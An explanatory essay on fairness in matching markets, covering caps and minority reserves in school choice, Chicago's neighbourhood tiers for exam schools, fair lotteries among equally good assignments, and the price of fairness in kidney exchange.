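Several American school districts used to limit how many majority pupils a school could admit, so that minority pupils had a better chance of a place. *Effective affirmative action in school choice* (Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim, 2013) lists Seattle, Louisville and Minneapolis among them. In 2007 the Supreme Court stopped districts from assigning pupils by race, but districts can still set targets in other ways. Jefferson County, Kentucky, requires its elementary schools to give between 15% and 50% of their seats to children from the area where the intended beneficiaries are most concentrated.

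Fuhito Kojima (2012), in *School choice: Impossibilities for affirmative action*, showed that such limits can hurt the pupils they should help. Che, Grenet and He (2025), in *Allocating Students to Schools*, work through his example, which has three pupils and two schools (the names here are invented). School A has two seats and School B has one. Eva and Finn belong to the majority and Gita to the minority. Eva and Finn both prefer A, Gita prefers B, and both schools rank Eva first, Finn second and Gita third. Under deferred acceptance without a cap, all three get their first choice. Then A limits itself to one majority pupil:

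1. Eva and Finn apply to A, which keeps Eva and has to reject Finn, although it has an empty seat.
2. Finn applies to B, which ranks him above Gita, so Gita loses her place.
3. Gita applies to A and gets the seat that Finn couldn't have.

Gita is the only minority pupil, and the cap has moved her from her first choice to her second. Finn has also lost his first choice, and nobody has gained. Changing which side proposes wouldn't help, because this is the only stable matching under the cap. Kojima proved that under every stable rule, there are cases like this one, in which a cap hurts all the minority pupils. The same is true of top trading cycles, a rule in which pupils in effect swap their priorities with each other.

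Hafalir and colleagues ran simulations to see whether such cases are rare. In some of the simulated markets, caps left up to 25% of minority pupils and 55% of majority pupils worse off. The caps matched the number of majority pupils each school could expect, but small random differences in what pupils wanted were enough to cause harm. Real districts have the same problem because they can't know in advance how many minority pupils will want a particular school. A parent who sued over Louisville's limits complained that the school had "plenty of empty seats."

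The harm comes from those empty seats. Liu (2021), in *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice*, shows that a cap produces the same result as an equivalent number of reserved seats if competition is strong enough or there are enough schools. A cap is therefore most likely to do harm in a small district, or at a school that few minority pupils list.

### Reserving seats instead

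Hafalir and colleagues proposed replacing the cap with a minority reserve. A school with 100 seats and a cap of 70 majority pupils would instead reserve 30 seats for minority pupils. At each step of deferred acceptance, the school fills the reserved seats with its highest-ranked minority applicants, then fills the remaining seats with the highest-ranked applicants of any group. If only 20 minority pupils apply, majority pupils can take the other 10 reserved seats.

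In Kojima's example, school A reserves one seat for a minority pupil. Gita doesn't apply there, so Finn can have it, and all three pupils get their first choice again.

Hafalir and colleagues prove that every pupil, minority or majority, does at least as well under reserves as under the equivalent caps. A stable assignment under caps may leave a school with an empty seat that some pupils want. The school can admit the highest-ranked of them, taking minority pupils first if the reserve isn't full. This may free a seat at another school, which can be filled in the same way. Each move helps a pupil and displaces nobody, so the process must end, and the resulting assignment is stable under reserves. Pupils also still do best by ranking schools honestly. In the simulations, switching from caps to reserves helped up to 30% of minority pupils and up to 50% of majority pupils.

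### What reserved seats still can't guarantee

The proof compares reserves with caps. When the comparison is with having no policy, Hafalir and colleagues can guarantee only that reserves leave at least one minority pupil no worse off. In an example adapted from their paper, three schools have one seat each, and all rank Hugo, a majority pupil, first, followed by Iris and then Jay, both minority pupils.

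| | Preference list | No reserved seats | Only X reserves its seat | All three schools reserve their seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | X, Y, Z | X | Y | Z |
| Iris | Y, X, Z | Y | X | Y |
| Jay | X, Z, Y | Z | Z | X |

When only X reserves its seat, Jay takes it from Hugo. Hugo then applies to Y and displaces Iris, who applies to X and displaces Jay. Jay ends up at Z, as he would have without the reserve, and Iris loses her first choice, so the reserve hurts one minority pupil and helps none.

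The problem disappears when all three schools reserve their seats, because Hugo can no longer displace Iris. More generally, Hafalir and colleagues prove that no minority pupil can lose if every school reserves at least as many seats as minority pupils would have won there without any policy. If every school reserves that number or fewer, the old assignment remains stable and the policy has little or no effect, as with Boston's neighbourhood priority. Minority pupils can lose when some schools have generous reserves and others have small ones. A district can avoid this by setting reserves from past years' results. If it used the current year's lists, families could change the reserves by changing their lists.

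Reserves also never hurt minority pupils when all pupils rank the schools in the same order and all schools rank the pupils in the same order. New York's exam schools come close to meeting these conditions. Even when the conditions don't hold, harm seems rare. In the simulations, reserves helped about 50 times as many minority pupils as they hurt.

Some economists have tried to remove the remaining risk. Kojima suggested a modest test: if a stronger policy changes minority pupils' results at all, it should make at least one of them better off. *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice* (Pápai, 2023) explains that no stable rule that uses caps or extra priority for minority pupils passes this test. In 2016, Battal Doğan proposed the first rule that does. It identifies minority pupils like Jay, who use a reserved seat to push out a majority pupil and later lose that seat themselves,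 then runs the procedure again with those pupils treated as part of the majority. Iris gets Y back, but Hugo also gets X, even though X's seat is reserved for minority pupils and Jay wants it. Jay's parents would have good reason to object. Since ordinary reserves so rarely cause harm, a district would probably do better to set their sizes carefully than to adopt a rule this hard to defend.

A school also can't fill its reserved seats if too few minority pupils apply. Che and colleagues describe work by Lars Ehlers and others on districts that treat their targets as strict minimums and maximums. In some cases, every assignment that meets the targets either treats someone unfairly or leaves a wanted seat empty. If schools instead give a group priority only until it reaches its target, there is always a fair assignment that leaves no wanted seat empty, but it may miss the target.

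*Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (Bleistein, Dagréou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a planner set the share of each group that should go to each type of school, for example 60% of poorer pupils to elite schools. The method then finds the assignment that meets these targets while minimising a total such as the distance pupils travel. Because meeting the targets exactly can make the matches much worse, the paper also offers two versions that meet them only approximately. The method doesn't use preference lists, so a city with school choice couldn't adopt it as it stands.

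Escobar and Huerta (2024), in *Segregation and affirmative action in school choice*, find in theory and in simulations with Chilean data that reserved places reduce segregation and increase the number of pupils who get their first choice. However, more pupils also end up in unattractive schools.

Reserves can also correct a disadvantage that no single institution has caused, like the one Castera and colleagues found when colleges agree more closely about one group's applicants than another's. In the earlier two-college example, the success rate was 17.7% for group A and 32.3% for group B. If each college reserved half its places for group A, both rates would be 25%.

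### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

Where the law doesn't allow a district to reserve places by race, the district can reserve them according to other circumstances and hope to reach many of the same pupils. Chicago did this at its selective exam schools after it stopped using racial quotas. It sorted neighbourhoods into four tiers by social and economic conditions, reserved an equal share of places for each tier and filled the remaining places by score alone.

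A district that can consider only neighbourhood, not group membership, may have to pass over more high-scoring pupils to admit the same number of minority pupils. Suppose a school has 100 places, 20 of the top 100 scorers belong to a minority, and the district wants 30 minority pupils. If it can consider group membership, it replaces the 10 lowest-scoring majority pupils with the next 10 minority pupils. If it can consider only neighbourhood, it admits the next pupils in line from poor neighbourhoods instead. Suppose half of these pupils belong to the minority, as do a tenth of the pupils they replace. Each replacement then adds only 0.4 minority pupils on average, so the district needs 25 replacements.

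Later replacements also lower the school's total score by more, because the school has to go further down one list and further up the other. If the first lowers the total by 1 point, the second by 2 and so on, 10 replacements lower it by 55 points and 25 lower it by 325. The school could have avoided about five-sixths of the 325-point loss by considering group membership directly.

In *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (2021), Glenn Ellison and Parag Pathak compared racial quotas with the race-neutral policy at Chicago's two most selective exam schools. They estimated that quotas could have achieved the same minority representation with about a quarter of the loss in entry scores. They found some better race-neutral policies, but none restored minority representation to its earlier level without a substantial loss.

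Ellison and Pathak found that the tiers were also less effective than racial quotas at increasing the number of low-income pupils, which matters if the aim is to help poor children rather than to increase racial diversity. Neighbourhood is a rough guide to a family's income, so the tiers help comfortable families who live in poor areas and miss poor families elsewhere. A district that wants more poor pupils might therefore do better to use each family's income, if it can check it.

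The loss in entry scores is a loss in quality only if the scores are accurate. If the test understates what pupils from poor neighbourhoods can do, as some researchers assume New York's does, part of the apparent loss in quality isn't real. The tiers would still be less precise than a racial quota, because they would require more replacements to reach the same number of minority pupils.

Reserving the same number of seats for each tier doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Che and colleagues note that the order in which a school fills its seats can favour a tier, depending on how that tier's scores are distributed, so the problem Boston discovered with neighbourhood priority can also arise here.

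### Drawing lots between equally good assignments

In some matching problems, applicants either qualify for a place or don't, and the aim is to fill as many places as possible. Suppose Ada, Bo and Cy each qualify for both of two jobs. There are six ways to fill both jobs, and each leaves one person out. A computer program has to pick one of the six, and if it works through the names alphabetically, Cy is left out every time.

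García-Soriano and Bonchi (2018), in *Fair-by-design matching*, warn that a computer program can favour people for reasons as trivial as alphabetical order or the date they applied. This bias is harder to find than the one in the old residency match, where a theorem shows which side the rule favours, because it may be impossible to say in advance whom a given program will leave out. Cy could fairly complain that another assignment, just as good overall for everyone else, would have given him a job.

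When three people compete for two jobs, a lottery that leaves each person out a third of the time gives everyone a two-thirds chance of a job. No lottery can do better for the person with the worst chance, because two jobs among three people give an average chance of two-thirds.

Picking at random among the possible assignments isn't always enough. Suppose Ada now qualifies only for the second job, while Bo and Cy still qualify for both. Four assignments fill both jobs.

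| First job | Second job | Left out | Probability if all assignments are equally likely | Probability in the fairest lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | Ada | Cy | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Cy | Ada | Bo | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Bo | Cy | Ada | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Cy | Bo | Ada | 1/4 | 1/6 |

If all four are equally likely, Ada has a one-half chance of a job, while Bo and Cy each have three-quarters. The lottery in the last column gives all three a two-thirds chance again.

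García-Soriano and Bonchi call a lottery "maxmin-fair" if nobody's chance can rise without lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. The chances in such a lottery can be unequal. Suppose three people compete for two jobs, and a fourth person, Dee, is the only one who qualifies for a third job. The maxmin-fair lottery gives Dee a job for certain and the others a two-thirds chance each. Lowering Dee's chance to two-thirds would leave the third job empty a third of the time without improving anyone else's chance.

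They prove that in this kind of problem the fairest lottery never has to leave an extra place empty. If a set of people can all have places at once, others can always be added, without anyone in the set losing a place, until the total is as large as possible. The lottery can therefore be limited to assignments that fill the most places. Their algorithm finds the fairest lottery in minutes, even with tens of millions of people and jobs.

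Random selection assumes that everyone who qualifies has an equally strong claim and cares only about getting a place. Kidney exchange fits these assumptions much better than the UK's foundation posts or the US residency match. The foundation posts don't fit because every applicant gets one. In a simple version of the residency match, drawing lots between stable matchings wouldn't help unmatched doctors, because the same doctors miss out in all of them.

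### Why fairness can cost transplants

More than 90,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney in 2025, and most people wait three to five years for one from a deceased donor. Some have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't compatible. Kidney exchange programmes let such pairs swap donors. In a two-way exchange, each donor gives to the other pair's patient. In a three-way exchange, each donor gives to the next pair's patient, in a circle. Surgeons usually operate at the same time so that no donor can back out, so programmes rarely allow larger circles. A donor without a patient of their own can also start a chain, in which each patient's donor gives to the next patient.

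Kidney exchange programmes usually aim for as many transplants as possible. Some patients are hard to match because they are highly sensitised, meaning they have antibodies against most donors' tissue, or because they have blood type O and can only receive a kidney from a type O donor. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) notes that a programme that only maximises the number of transplants could pass over these patients repeatedly.

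If only two-way exchanges are allowed, giving these patients a chance does not reduce the number of transplants. Suppose the software leaves out pair A, which could exchange with pair B, because B is exchanging with pair C. Matching A with B instead leaves out C but still produces two transplants.

Three-way kidney exchanges can create a conflict between including a particular patient and arranging the most transplants. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) gives an example in which pair 1 can exchange only with pair 2, but pair 2 can also join a three-way exchange with pairs 3 and 4. Matching pairs 1 and 2 gives two transplants, while the three-way exchange gives three but leaves out pair 1.

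| What the lottery maximises | Chance for pair 1 | Chance for pair 2 | Chance for pairs 3 and 4 | Average number of transplants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transplants | 0% | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| All four chances multiplied together | 33% | 100% | 67% | 2.67 |
| The lowest chance | 50% | 100% | 50% | 2.5 |

Researchers call the loss the price of fairness:

price of fairness = (most transplants possible − transplants under the fair rule) / most transplants possible.

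In this example, giving the worst-off pair the best possible chance lowers the expected number of matched pairs by 0.5 from a maximum of 3, or about 17%. Maximising the product of the pairs' chances is a compromise that lowers it by about 11%.

Chang and colleagues prove that in any one matching run with two-way and three-way exchanges, including a particular pair reduces the number of transplants by at most three, as long as the pair can take part in some exchange. In the worst case, the pair's two partners each leave a separate three-way exchange, so three patients get a kidney instead of six. If the programme allowed four-way exchanges, the maximum loss would rise to eight.

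### The theoretical bound and the measured losses

John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm introduced the price of fairness, the relative loss of efficiency under a fair rule, to kidney exchange in 2014. They studied rules that give priority to highly sensitised patients. *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation* (Zhang, Dai and Li, 2025) reports their theoretical upper bound on this loss as 2/33, or about 6%, in a very large pool. The loss is small because each pair in such a pool has so many possible partners that the software can nearly always find another exchange for anyone it displaces.

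Real pools are smaller and have fewer compatible pairs. Chang and colleagues used 25 pools based on real records from the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation, a US exchange programme, each with 200 pairs and 10 donors without a patient. They also generated artificial pools of the same size from the programme's statistics. The artificial pools had almost four times as many compatible links, which suggests that using such models can lead researchers to underestimate the losses from making allocation fairer.

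Zhang and colleagues measured the loss from imposing a different kind of fairness. Women who have been pregnant are more likely to be highly sensitised, so a programme that gave men and women equal success rates overall would put highly sensitised men at a disadvantage. They instead use a form of conditional parity, which requires similar success rates for protected groups, such as men and women or patients of different races, at the same level of sensitisation.

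In simulated pools of 80 white and 20 non-white patients, a loose version of the requirement reduced the number of transplants by 0.7%, and a strict version reduced it by 6.3%. In theory, the loss is below 1% in very large pools with realistic blood types. The strict version probably caused a much larger loss partly because each simulated pool had only two highly sensitised non-white patients, so small differences in luck produced large differences in rates. The requirement also doesn't help highly sensitised patients as a whole, since it only compares them with each other.

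### Fairer choices without fewer transplants

A programme can be fairer without giving up any transplants if it changes how it chooses among the solutions that achieve the maximum number. Chang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing: accepting whatever solution the usual software returned, shuffling the order of the data before running the software, and calculating the lottery that gives the worst-off pairs the best chance. In the real pools, the calculated lottery gave a one-in-five chance to pairs that the usual software almost never picked. Shuffling did nearly as well and is much easier to set up.

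Some patient-donor pairs can't take part in any exchange without reducing the total number of transplants. In about half of the real pools, accepting at most one fewer transplant would have given every pair with a possible two-way or three-way exchange a chance of being selected.

Chang and colleagues also simulated a programme over 25 months, with a new pool of patients joining every 30 days. It used only two-way exchanges and the scoring system of the US transplant network, which already favours patients who have waited longer.

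| Method | Patients matched | Average wait (months) | Wait exceeded by the slowest tenth (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual software | 1,243.5 | 3.71 | 11.10 |
| Shuffled data | 1,243.5 | 3.53 | 10.43 |
| Fairest lottery | 1,243.4 | 3.52 | 10.43 |

The fairer methods shortened the average wait by about six days, and the wait of the tenth of patients who waited longest by at least about 20 days, while the number of transplants barely changed. However, these figures cover only patients who found a match. About 5,000 pairs joined over the 25 months, so roughly three-quarters were still waiting at the end, probably including most of the hardest to match.

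Allowing three-way exchanges made a much larger difference, raising the number of matches from about 1,244 to 1,531 and cutting the average wait to 2.94 months under the usual software, or 2.80 with shuffling. Longer chains may also help. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* describes a 2012 study in which longer chains reached more highly sensitised patients without reducing other patients' chances.

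Shuffling therefore seems worth doing in any programme that doesn't already do it. Giving up transplants for a fairer rule is harder to justify. At the theoretical bound of 6%, a programme that could arrange 1,000 transplants would arrange about 60 fewer. But a patient who loses an easy match may soon find another, while a highly sensitised patient may not get a second offer. The overall loss depends on how many of the 60 patients who missed out would get a kidney in a later round, which can't be calculated from a single round.
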